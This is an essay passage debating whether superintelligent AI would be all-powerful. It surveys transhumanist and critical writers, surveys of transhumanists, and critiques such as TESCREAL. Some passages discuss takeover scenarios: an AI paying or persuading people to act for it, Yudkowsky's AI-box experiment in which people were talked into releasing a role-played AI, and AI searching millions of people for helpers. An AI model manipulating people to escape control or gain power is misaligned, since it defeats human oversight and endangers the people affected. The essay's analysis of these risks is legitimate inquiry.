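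These examples are not very convincing. Vets put unwilling cats into carriers every day, using towels, food and occasionally sedatives. The army sent only three men with two machine guns against about 20,000 emus in 1932. The farmers did not give up when it failed, and two years later the government paid bounties on more than 57,000 emus in six months. Humans succeeded after replacing a bad plan, as believers in superintelligence would predict. Still, the army's failure does show that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee success at the first attempt.

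Cegłowski made a stronger argument about tools and materials, which is that the ability to make things belongs to a whole civilization rather than to any individual mind. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, he said, it would take centuries before they could make microchips again. They would know exactly what to do, but they would have no mines, chemicals or precision machines.

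Defenders reply that a superintelligence, unlike someone on a desert island, would be connected to a civilization with mines and factories it could use. In a debate at Understanding AI, one participant pointed out that a new rocket needs physical tests however many AIs work on the design. Another answered that an AI could get money and then pay or persuade people "to be its hands". Most human leaders get things done this way, and it could make an AI very powerful. But an AI that relied on people could not remake the world over a weekend, because people work at human speed, need materials and make mistakes.

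According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first and might have to manipulate them. In 2002 Yudkowsky tested whether this could work by playing an AI locked in a box. He had two hours to persuade another person, in a text conversation, to let him out. At least two people did so, despite knowing that the "AI" was supposed to be dangerous and had nothing of value to offer them. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, and by his own account he later lost two of three more games. The experiment shows that some people can be persuaded to open the box, but not how many.

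### Institutions and permission

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the obstacles that take longest to overcome are social. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which changed the world only after factories had spent decades reorganizing around it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later that year, they write that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. American air traffic control, for instance, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology for organizational reasons that a better computer program would not remove.

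Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, two of the skills it would need to outmanoeuvre humans. They think that good forecasters with simple tools already get most of what they can from the available data, whereas chess rewards enormous amounts of calculation. Alexander replied that humans did not evolve to forecast, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools as well as biology, and that people can use AI themselves.

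Even if they are right about persuasion, an AI would not have to persuade everybody. It could write to millions of people at once and look for the few willing to help. In *That Alien Message*, one gullible being is enough.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The argument from institutions is also stronger for some uses of AI than for others. A hospital may take years to approve an AI system that doctors want to use, but its approval process doesn't delay a criminal who uses AI to break into its computers.

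### Proofs and laboratories in 2026

AI has achieved most in subjects where thought alone is enough. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, which the world's best mathematicians had failed to prove. A proof needs no materials, and a computer can check each attempt almost immediately, so the AI can fail thousands of times while a biologist waits for one set of cells to grow.

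In cryptography, thought alone can have practical consequences. HAWK was designed to produce digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic reported that one researcher and its Claude Mythos Preview model had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. If a key's strength falls from 128 bits to 64, for example, an attacker needs 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

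Nobody was using HAWK, so the attack gave no one control of anything. But computers use digital signatures to decide which software updates to trust, and an attacker who could forge these signatures might take over real machines. The attack is the best recent support for claim 5, because it suggests that a mathematical discovery may be all an attacker needs to get past a mathematical protection.

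Other discoveries still require hardware before anyone can use them. In November an internal Claude model found a new quantum algorithm for certain problems in lattice cryptography, another method of protecting data. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the algorithm did not break the current American standards. Running an improved version would also require a sufficiently large quantum computer.

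An experiment in a real laboratory gave a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. About 5% of the group with AI and 7% of the group without it completed a core set of tasks, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so the models may have helped a little.

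The trial is good evidence that knowing what to do is different from being able to do it. Even if an AI described a procedure perfectly, a novice could still contaminate the sample. But AI has improved a lot since mid-2025, and the trial did not test what an AI could achieve with skilled technicians or laboratory robots. It is therefore weak evidence about the AI that Amodei imagines, which would direct the research instead of advising beginners.

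### Dangerous without being all-powerful

The obstacles described above are good reasons to reject claim 5, but they do not show that advanced AI would be safe. Smallpox, which has no intelligence, killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would only have to overcome the defences people actually had, which is much easier than becoming all-powerful.

Many people who reject the idea of an all-powerful AI are worried for this reason. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei warns that the same AI he described in his optimistic essay, with the same limits, could threaten civilization. Some of those limits would hold back a harmful AI less than a helpful one. A new medicine has to be safe for nearly everyone who takes it, and its makers need volunteers, trials and official approval. An AI building a weapon would not have to make it safe, and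 if it was willing to break the law, it would not wait for approval.

Critics sometimes overlook this when they attack the more extreme scenarios. In a blog post named after Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson questions the part where an AI invents self-replicating nanotechnology that covers the Earth in hours or days. He suspects that the story leaves out "practical bottlenecks". A commenter went further and wrote that every such scenario comes down to an AI indistinguishable from magic.

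*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes several scenarios that need no miraculous technology. People might deliberately use AI to cause harm, or competing companies might put unsafe systems in charge of essential services. People might also hand over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back. In the last case, people would have given the AI its great power, and it might not be better than them at everything.

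Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish a serious disaster from extinction. Humans live all over the world in very different conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why no group would survive and recover. The danger an AI poses depends on what it has access to as well as its intelligence. A brilliant AI without access to laboratories, money or weapons may be less dangerous than a mediocre one that controls a power grid.

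## What transhumanists have said about the limits of AI

Transhumanists raised some of the objections to an all-powerful AI long before the critics now known for them, such as Kevin Kelly, whose essay on "thinkism" appeared in 2008. In 1998 the philosopher Max More, who had co-founded the Extropians' organisation, argued that even superfast minds would have to wait for experiments and get people to cooperate. He was answering fellow transhumanists, who disagreed about almost every step from self-improvement to unlimited power.

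### The Transhumanist FAQ

The nearest thing to an official transhumanist view is in *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003), a booklet published by the World Transhumanist Association. According to the website that now hosts it, the aim was a "broadly based consensus articulation of the basics of responsible transhumanism".

The booklet defines superintelligence much as Bostrom's 2014 book does, and its definition does not mention unlimited power. *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998), a draft he sent to the Extropians' mailing list, uses almost the same words and leaves open whether such an intellect would be conscious. In 2003 he reported that many transhumanists, but not all, expected superintelligence before 2050.

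He is more guarded about the singularity, which he describes as something "some thinkers conjecture". He describes Good's feedback loop and says it might transform the world within months, days or even hours, but adds that transhumanists "differ widely" in how probable they think this is. In the booklet he therefore sets out the first three claims of the omnipotence belief, in a form without infinities, but does not ask transhumanists to accept them.

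It comes closest to claim 5, that enough intelligence can do anything, in a passage about physics. Bostrom mentions that people sometimes suggest a society after the singularity might discover new laws of nature, or overlooked consequences of the known ones, and use them to create wormholes, start new universes or travel back in time. He does not endorse this suggestion, which is about what physics might permit. A civilization that could build a wormhole might still be unable to do many other things.

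Elsewhere he writes that the first superintelligence "may become very powerful" because it would plan better than people and could quickly develop new technologies. He meant this as a warning, since he thought it could cause human extinction if its designers gave it the wrong goals.

### The debate on Vinge's essay

In 1998 Hanson asked more than thirty people to comment on Vinge's 1993 essay for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen sent comments, but Good, Minsky, Moravec, Drexler and Kelly, who were also invited, did not. Not every contributor was a transhumanist, and few accepted Vinge's account without changes. The anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted most of the discussion in 2013.

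Hanson repeated his 1996 objection that getting smarter might become steadily harder, and now gave examples. Average IQ scores had risen for a century and computers had helped chip designers for decades, yet chips had not improved any faster as a result. Chips had become harder to design as their designers became more capable.

Alexander Chislenko, another transhumanist, doubted that faster hardware would be enough. If people could imitate the mind of a small insect in 1998 and had computers a million times as powerful forty years later, he wrote, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects". He thought that going further would require better design methods. AI has since gone far beyond insects, but this took new training methods as well as faster chips.

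In one of his two objections, More doubted that human-level AI would quickly make itself superintelligent, since scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not made themselves smarter. This argument is weaker now, because an AI company can run thousands of copies of a model and test changes to it in days, whereas scientists cannot copy or edit their own brains.

His other objection has held up better. He argued that a superintelligence would need money, organisations and the help of slower minds, so its effects would spread through the economy gradually. Although More hoped to become superintelligent himself, he did not think he could change the world single-handedly. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and thought enormous gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

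The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford thought that a "simple resistive term" could always remove a singularity from an equation. He was thinking of breakdowns, power failures and hostile neighbours. For example, the equation dA/dt = A² goes to infinity in a finite time, but subtracting a millionth of A³ from the right-hand side makes A level off at a million. The extra term is hard to notice at first, since it slows growth by only 1% when A has reached 10,000. Benford's point is correct, but it doesn't show whether growth would level off early enough to matter.

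Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who later worked at Oxford, asked what it would take for a new technology to give its first owner practically unlimited power over everybody else. It would have to be a technology that no other technology could stop and nobody could hide from. The owner would have to detect and prevent every rival project, and be willing to face desperate counterattacks. Nuclear weapons did not meet these conditions, because the United States could not stop other countries from building them. Sandberg thought superintelligence would probably not meet them either, because there would be earlier prototypes and competing groups.

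He also thought that a small group could hardly get ahead in everything, because advanced projects need specialists from many fields. He guessed that the smallest group that could keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between a small nation and the whole world economy in size. An AI that could copy itself might supply its own specialists, so this argument is weaker against AI than against a company or a country.

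The physicist Michael Nielsen criticized what he called the "Defeatist Hypothesis", the idea that new technology will make possible anything the laws of physics allow, so there is no point in making predictions. He argued that people do not yet know what the laws allow. In 1982, for example, physicists proved that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state, using mathematics that had been available since the 1920s. Work of this kind sets limits on a superintelligence before anyone has built one. Nielsen also doubted that a very intelligent machine would necessarily try to dominate people, and gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president.

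Several contributors rejected Vinge's "opaque wall across the future". Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish, unlike people, cannot think abstractly. Damien Sullivan, an Extropian, went further, suggesting that a person with enough time could understand anything a superintelligence could explain, a view Egan and Deutsch share. Bostrom separated three ideas that Vinge had combined: very steep progress, superintelligence, and a future that nobody can predict. He thought the first two could be true without the third, because what happened afterwards would depend largely on the values of whoever was in charge.

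Other contributors complained about how people discussed the subject. Peter McCluskey wanted a new name for the singularity because the mathematical term led people to expect a sudden vertical jump. Mitchell Porter proposed a large table of scenarios to show the assumptions behind each one. The novelist David Brin saw a long tradition of clever people hoping to escape ordinary life, but still thought a singularity very likely, mainly because he found the alternative too awful to accept.

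Bostrom expected more of superintelligence than most of the others. He thought it would soon develop nanotechnology and would then be very able to shape the world to its values. But he thought it would not turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days without nanotechnology, and that even with nanotechnology it would expand into space slower than light. The Australian writer Damien Broderick was less restrained, and wrote that there "might be no limits to what we can discover, and do" once progress had become fast enough.

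Vinge gave a modest answer in the message that Hanson (1998) passed on to the Extropians in *Singularity*. He reduced his case to two claims, that superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and that it would lead to progress that people would find harder to understand than past advances. He added that this left the form of the world afterwards "not at all specified".

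### Nine meanings of "singularity"

Eleven years later, *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) listed nine meanings that writers had given the term, including accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a date beyond which prediction fails. The last is "infinite progress", in which something grows to infinity in a finite time. Sandberg wrote that "few, if any" people found this plausible.

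The possible exception he named was the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that life could process an infinite amount of information while the universe collapsed at the end of time. Tipler identified this final state with God, so he predicted something all-powerful. But it would arrive many billions of years from now, not soon after a program rewrote itself. Astronomers have also since found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which counts against a collapse.

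One of the other meanings is almost the opposite of infinite progress. Sandberg traces it partly to the Extropians' own list of questions and answers. Suppose that there is a finite amount, K, of useful knowledge to discover, and that X is the amount people already have. A standard equation for this is

dX/dt = r(K − X)X,

where r is a constant. Growth is nearly exponential at first, reaches its fastest when half the knowledge is known, and then slows as X approaches K. On this definition, the singularity is the halfway point, after which progress slows down. Anyone who uses the word in this way accepts a ceiling, and so rejects the strongest form of claim 3, that the gains accelerate without limit.

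Sandberg thought very fast growth quite likely if people learned to copy minds, either as AI or as simulated brains. Like Solomonoff, he took an infinity in a model as a sign that the model would stop applying before that point was reached. He also criticized attempts to date the singularity from lists of historical turning points, because people can easily choose events that fit what they expect. He noted that one such formula, which gave the year 2053, rested on only five data points.

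### More and Kurzweil

More returned to the subject in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil 2002), an exchange with Kurzweil, whose books have done most to popularize the singularity. They discussed three versions of the idea. In one, change becomes so fast that people cannot see past a certain date. In another, which More associated with Moravec, superintelligent machines appear immediately after human-level AI and leave people behind. More preferred the third, his surge, in which people gradually improve themselves and the rate of change "need not remotely approach infinity". His best guess for the date was around the middle of the century.

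He also worried that phrases such as Vinge's "in the blink of an eye" came dangerously close to encouraging belief in a "Future Rapture", a reference to the moment when some Christians expect God to take believers to heaven. He had a practical reason for concern, because he knew people who hoped to live for centuries but apparently did not exercise or eat well, expecting medical technology to cure ageing in time.

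Kurzweil shared More's dislike of passive waiting, though he suggested that religions might have borrowed the hope of salvation from the singularity rather than the other way round. He was much surer than More that nothing could stop technological progress. But he agreed that in a surge "the growth rate never becomes literally infinite". In a discussion with Vinge and Moravec, published in 2003, he explained why he preferred equations without infinity.

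As Ord notes, Kurzweil found it hard to see how people could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". He suggested that knowledge, A, might instead grow according to the equation

dA/dt = kA log A.

He justified the equation by pointing to computer networks. Doubling the number of users doubles the number of people who benefit, which gives the factor A. Each user also benefits a little more from the larger network, but much less than twice as much, which gives the logarithm. Under this equation, A is squared at regular intervals. If A starts at 10 and the interval is ten years, A is 100 after ten years, 10,000 after twenty and 10¹⁶ after forty. After a century it is 1 followed by 1,024 zeros, but it never becomes infinite.

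Kurzweil's best-known model also avoids infinity, but only because of an assumption that Sandberg questioned. Knowledge in the model grows in proportion to itself and to the available computing resources, while those resources grow exponentially no matter how much is known. Sandberg saw no reason for resources to grow independently of knowledge, since a more knowledgeable society would presumably build computers faster. If knowledge speeds up the growth of resources even slightly, the model goes to infinity at a definite date. So Kurzweil's theory of accelerating returns did not itself rule out infinity. He believed on other grounds that the world was finite and chose equations to match.

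Kurzweil repeated the point in the epilogue of his best-known book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he writes that the singularity "does not achieve infinite levels of computation, memory, or any other measurable attribute". He puts the computing capacity of the universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations a second, or perhaps 10¹²⁰ if some speculative physics is right.

However, these limits are so high that he still writes as if there were almost none. He expects our civilization to reach 10⁶⁰ calculations a second by 2099, and writes that its abilities may seem infinite "for all practical purposes" to people today. He thinks our descendants will probably find a way to create and colonize other universes if one exists, and that their intelligence could then exceed any finite level. He ends the book by predicting that evolution through technology will continue "until the entire universe is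 at our fingertips".

Kurzweil therefore accepts a limit in principle but raises the possibility of escaping it. His position is close to the version of claim 5 in which a superintelligence can do whatever physics allows. It differs from the omnipotence belief mainly in who gains the power and how fast. He imagines a civilization of people who have merged with their machines over decades, whereas the omnipotence belief involves a single program that rewrites itself within days.

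### Unbeatable without being all-knowing

Yudkowsky's later work explains more carefully what it means for a machine to be smarter than everyone. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site he helped to found, calls an agent "efficient" relative to you if it never makes a mistake that you can predict in advance. The definition has separate parts for beliefs and plans.

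The example for beliefs is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. You shouldn't assume that a superintelligence knows the exact number, but you also shouldn't expect it to guess 10% too high, because it could follow the same reasoning as you and correct its guess. If X is the true number and Y is the machine's estimate, then your expected value of X − Y, given everything you know, is zero. Y may still be badly wrong, but you can't say in which direction.

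The closest everyday comparison is the stock market, which is hard to beat even though share prices often turn out to be wrong. Hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% change in large companies' shares over the next month.

An agent is efficient at planning if its plans serve its goals at least as well as the best plan you could suggest, given the options it has. An amateur watching a strong chess program should assume that a strange-looking move is a good one, but a grandmaster with hours to think may sometimes find a better move. Companies are far from efficient, since outsiders often spot their mistakes years before the managers correct them.

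The words "the options it has" matter because an engine can be efficient relative to its opponent and still lose. titotal beat Stockfish after taking away its queen, even though titotal could not have found better moves for Stockfish.

In the discussion below the entry, one reader objected that hardly any argument about the dangers of AI needs a machine that is smarter than people in every way, and that for most of them a machine that is better in some ways is enough. The reply was that efficiency is admittedly often a stronger assumption than the argument requires, but that it serves as a short answer to people who expect a superintelligence to overlook something obvious.

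Yudkowsky still uses the idea. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to his and Soares's 2025 book, makes the same comparisons with chess and the stock market, and advises readers to assume that a much smarter opponent can see any flaw they see in its plan. This is reasonable advice, but it does not imply that the opponent has a winning plan, which Yudkowsky has to argue for separately.

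### What the surveys found

These writers were prominent, and ordinary transhumanists might have held cruder views. The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members several times in the 2000s. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008), a critical blog post, gives some results from the newly released third survey. About 90% of respondents were men. Almost a third of respondents thought "that emerging technologies will cause an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040".

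Reynolds took this to mean that many transhumanists were promoting technologies they expected to do great harm. He may be right, but "cataclysmic" can also mean violent and sudden, so someone who hoped for a singularity might have agreed too. About two-thirds did not make the prediction, even though it requires neither unlimited power nor AI.

The sociologist James Hughes, who had run the association, repeated the question in 2013 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, changing the date to 2050. He reports in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes 2013) that almost half of the respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent. A quarter supported only transhumanism, and about a third supported neither. A third of the transhumanists were hostile or indifferent to singularitarianism.

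Even supporters of singularitarianism disagreed about what it meant. Only 52% of them expected abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2050, compared with 31% of everyone else. Hughes concluded that it was unclear what they meant by the singularity. He mentions people who think that greater-than-human intelligence will suddenly solve all of humanity's problems, which is close to the omnipotence belief, but he suspects that they are a minority even among singularitarians. In an article in *Zygon*, Hughes treats "Singularitarian millennialism" as one of several kinds of transhumanism, alongside libertarian, liberal, religious and left-wing ones.

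A question in the Terasem survey, which Hughes's institute, IEET, published in 2012, produced a higher figure. Asked what they predicted for the next 50 to 100 years, 56.5% of respondents chose "Accelerating progress, then Singularity", while 25.8% chose slow progress and 13.3% expected humans to expand through the solar system. People who expected any kind of singularity, including More's gradual surge, would presumably have chosen the first answer.

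Neither Reynolds nor Hughes says how many people answered, and the members and readers who fill in such surveys may be more enthusiastic than those who don't. The questions also concern much weaker claims than 4 and 5. But the results do show that transhumanists disagreed about whether there would be a sudden break at all.

### Who held which claims

The table leaves out claim 1, that a program can rewrite itself to be better, because these writers mostly took it for granted.

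| Writer and period | Smarter minds make still smarter ones | Acceleration | Ceiling on intelligence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1996–2001 | yes | to infinity, in 1996 | none that matters | almost anything |
| Hanson, 1998 | yes, but with growing difficulty | no sudden jump | no clear view | no clear view |
| More, 1998–2002 | yes, slowly at first | a surge over years or decades | no clear view | limited by money, people and experiments |
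| Bostrom, 1998–2003 | yes | possibly very fast | no clear view | very great, within physics |
| Sandberg, 1998–2009 | plausible | fast but finite | possibly, if useful knowledge is finite | unlikely to dominate everyone |
| Kurzweil, 2002–2005 | yes | faster than exponential but finite | about 10⁹⁰ calculations a second, unless there are other universes | close to anything physics allows |
| Yudkowsky, since about 2013 | yes | probably large gains | far above the human level | enough to defeat humanity, but not all-knowing |

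Of these writers, only the young Yudkowsky clearly held the omnipotence belief in its usual form. In the 1998 debate, he wrote that the final stage of self-improvement could take "a fraction of a second" and that afterwards even "our physics" would evaporate. The next closest is Broderick's remark that there might be no limits, followed by Kurzweil's closing lines.

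## How the belief came to be attributed to transhumanists

Critics have attributed the omnipotence belief, or something like it, to transhumanists in general, although few besides the young Yudkowsky clearly held it. Some described real people fairly accurately. Others made a different accusation, about religion or politics, that readers can easily mistake for this one.

### Egan's omnipotent seed AI

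The novelist Greg Egan made the accusation most directly. Many transhumanists admire his stories about people who live as software, but in the 2009 interview with Blackford he explained why he did not admire them in return. He said he was utterly amazed by the transhumanist idea that people should hand the planet over to a benign superintelligent AI as quickly as possible, so that a hostile one could not enslave them first. In his account, someone would write a seed AI that made itself cleverer, and so better at rewriting itself, until it was "effectively omnipotent".

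This is almost exactly the omnipotence belief. Egan said that people who thought it overwhelmingly likely were "waving their hands at close to the speed of light", though he did not say that it was impossible.

Egan complained more broadly that many transhumanists had forgotten the difference between science and ideas that are good enough for science fiction. A novelist can use any technology that does not obviously break the laws of physics. Egan said an awful lot of transhumanists assumed that if such a technology was also desirable, it would be possible, practical and perhaps coming soon. He mentioned an email from one who thought it criminal that not every intelligent person was working on uploading (copying human minds into computers), since immortal software would have no serious problems. Egan answered that if cheap uploading arrived within ten years, the upheaval could easily cause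 more bloodshed than an ordinary century.

He shared some of the transhumanists' hopes. He told Blackford that he was as much in favour of universal immortality as anyone. In another interview that year, he said it would be absurd to imagine humanity flourishing for ten thousand years without becoming as robust as uploading would make it. He disagreed with them mainly about how soon such things would happen and how sure anyone could be that they would.

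Egan's description fits Yudkowsky's 2001 documents well, which describe a seed AI and a benign Sysop. The surveys suggest that a minority of transhumanists held this view. Egan did not say how many did, so a reader of the interview could easily conclude that it was the movement's standard opinion.

Egan's novel *Zendegi* (2010) satirized the idea. Its Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project plans to build an AI that will design a better successor, and so on, until "a being of truly God-like powers" emerges within weeks or perhaps hours. A billionaire gives the Project his fortune, hoping this being will make him immortal. He dies disappointed, and the Project spends five billion dollars on salaries and discussions.

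Another character in *Zendegi*, Nate Caplan, announces that his IQ is 160 and offers half a million dollars to be the first person uploaded. His blog is called Overpowering Falsehood. A LessWrong post, *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, identified the blog as Overcoming Bias, which Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote for, and the Project as Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. The post quoted a reviewer who found the satire too feeble to hurt anyone. It also pointed out that Yudkowsky greatly admired Egan. He had called *Permutation City* the best science fiction book ever written and said that *Diaspora* affected his "entire train of thought about the Singularity".

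Readers of the post disagreed about what Egan had done. One thought Egan had partly made his own monster. Another replied that the passage in *Diaspora* had influenced Yudkowsky as an example of something that should not happen. A third, who had read *Zendegi*, found it odd that Egan warned of the moral dangers of brain-like AI while mocking people who worried about the same dangers. This reader thought Egan saw the group from a distance, so its members all seemed alike to him, selfish and highly competent. Not all the readers believed in the godlike machine, and one said he would not bet money on it.

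The fictional Project is also more confident of success than its real-life model was. By 2010 Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would probably be a disaster unless people first solved some very difficult problems.

### Carrico's hidden gods

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric and wrote a political blog, had made a more complicated accusation two years before Egan's interview. He argued in *A Superlative Schema* (Carrico, 2007) that futurists had turned the traditional attributes of God into technologies. He also thought that each of these imaginary technologies got what sense it had from ordinary human work:

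| Attribute of God | Futurist version | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| all-knowing | superintelligence | science and other well-founded knowledge |
| all-powerful | greatly increased abilities, especially a very long life | healthcare that people freely choose |
| perfectly good | material abundance for everyone | public investment and cooperation |

Carrico compared the futurists to a child who cannot imagine an infinite God and instead pictures an old man with a beard in a stone chair. Living for several centuries is a goal people can work towards, unlike omnipotence.

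He therefore claimed that futurists disown the religious wish but still get their enthusiasm from it, and did not accuse transhumanists of expecting literal omnipotence. He wrote that no technology could provide omnipotence, and he doubted that the idea made sense. For example, a being that knows everything in advance already knows what it will do, so it is hard to see how it could also be free to do anything.

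That claim is difficult to test. If a transhumanist says that she wants to live to 150 and has no desire to be a god, Carrico can reply that she would naturally deny it. But someone who never had the desire would also deny it, and the essay offers no further evidence to distinguish the two cases.

His scheme also lacks claim 5, that enough intelligence produces unlimited power, which is the most important step in the omnipotence belief. It puts superintelligence under knowledge and long life under power.

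Transhumanists answered Carrico in the comments. Anne Corwin wrote that she had adopted the word "transhumanist" casually, because it seemed to mean "sort of like secular humanism, but with life extension". She thought longevity was a poor match for omnipotence, since a truck can crush someone who would otherwise live for centuries. But she had the impression that the most extreme futurists wanted something like "actual omnipotence". Carrico replied that he was proposing loose correlations rather than exact parallels.

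Another commenter quoted a message to the Extropians in which Damien Broderick said that immortality, if it meant being unable to die, was a contradiction in terms for anything made of parts. Even Broderick, who had written boldly in the 1998 debate, corrected this kind of exaggeration.

The most careful reply came from a commenter called "Utilitarian" under *The Superlative Summary* (Carrico, 2007), who set out Carrico's criticisms in ten points and accepted several of them. Utilitarian agreed that words such as "immortality", taken literally, described things that people would almost certainly never achieve. Utilitarian also agreed that nanotechnology enthusiasts paid too little attention to politics and that many transhumanists gave too little weight to mainstream scientists' doubts.

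In a comment, Utilitarian rejected the charge that an intelligence explosion was a religious idea, saying that a period in which self-improvement feeds on itself "just doesn't seem transcendental to me". This is a good answer, because feedback is an ordinary physical process. Nuclear reactors depend on it, and people can investigate whether AI research has enough of it to cause an intelligence explosion.

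Carrico refused to discuss whether superintelligence was feasible until its supporters knew what "intelligent" meant. The demand was reasonable, and people still disagree about the answer. But he also thought there was almost no chance that anyone would deliberately build an advanced AI. That now looks wrong, since AI proves theorems that the world's best mathematicians had been unable to prove.

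### The rapture of the nerds

Many people know the comparison to religion from a joke. In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), a character dismisses the singularity as "the Rapture for nerds". The phrase spread in slightly different forms, and Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross titled their 2012 novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*.

The joke applies to people who neglect the present because they expect a superintelligence to rescue them. Max More criticized fellow transhumanists for this in 2002. The joke doesn't apply to people who expect one to kill everybody, as Yudkowsky now does. It also doesn't indicate how powerful the machine would be, since a rescuer needs only enough power for the rescue.

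Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, studied the resemblance seriously in a 2008 article and in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared popular works by Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, he argued, people feel alienated from a world divided between good and bad, and look forward to a new world where they will have purified bodies. In the modern version, they enter the new world by copying their minds into machines, and its arrival is guaranteed by evolution rather than by God.

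Geraci's comparison fits Kurzweil fairly well, since Kurzweil ends *The Singularity Is Near* with the whole universe at humanity's fingertips. But Geraci was writing about a promise of immortality and a transformed world, not the claim that one self-modifying program could do anything. Moravec's forecast, for instance, did not need an intelligence explosion. The article also relied on a few popular authors, who may not be typical of transhumanists.

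A prediction's resemblance to religion does not show that it is false. Utilitarian made this point to Carrico by comparing homeopathic remedies with antibiotics. People take both because they want to get well, so their motive is not evidence of which one works.

### TESCREAL

The best-known recent portrayal groups transhumanists with several other movements under the acronym TESCREAL, coined by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here is a modern philosophy of expansion into space, close to the Extropians' own, and rationalism is the community around Yudkowsky that tries to reason better. Effective altruists look for the ways of doing the most good. Longtermists, who once included Torres, think our effects on the distant future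 are among the most important considerations in ethics.

In the 2023 Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argued that a "techno-utopian" vision is central to these ideas. In this vision, people would become immortal, redesign themselves and fill the universe with trillions of descendants, and building a superintelligent AI would be the most straightforward way to achieve this. The vision is extremely ambitious, but achieving it would not make people omnipotent.

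The main academic statement is a 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. They argue that the values behind the effort to build AGI go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. In their view, AI developers talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" while building systems that harm marginalized groups and concentrate power. They want researchers to work on defined tasks instead. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, emphasizes their objection that nobody has defined what an AGI is for. Without a defined purpose, an AGI is hard to test, since an engineer cannot check that it is safe for every possible use.

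None of these arguments depends on anyone believing that AI will become all-powerful. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, mainly ridicules executives who promise utopia "any day now" and ask for seven trillion dollars to build it. An executive could make that promise cynically, or could sincerely expect AI to be extremely useful but not all-powerful.

The sociologist James Hughes, who surveyed transhumanists, wrote a reply with Eli Sennesh called "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". As the title suggests, they thought the grouping resembled a conspiracy theory and overlooked a left-wing tradition of hope about technology. In 2025, two years after Torres's article, they were still arguing against the acronym on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times*, where they also discussed the limits of what they called bourgeois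 futurism. Hughes is a counterexample to the cruder versions of the TESCREAL theory, since he is a transhumanist who criticizes Silicon Valley from the left.

David Wood, a transhumanist and former executive at a smartphone software company, offered himself as another counterexample in Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism*. He accepts transhumanism, the T in TESCREAL, but not longtermism, the L, because he cares more about people alive today than about vast numbers of possible future people. He compared using the acronym to arguing that all Christians reject evolution because some do. Wood takes self-improving AI very seriously. He thinks AI could take control of the world from humans, perhaps within a few decades, and wants people to prepare for this carefully. This doesn't commit him to believing that AI would be all-powerful, because an AI with limits could still take control.

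Ozy Brennan was more sympathetic to the label in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, and gave the example of Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that delaying it will let people die whom AI could have saved. They disagree about almost everything, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is one of the most important technologies, and that humanity's descendants should spread among the stars. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree on most political questions.

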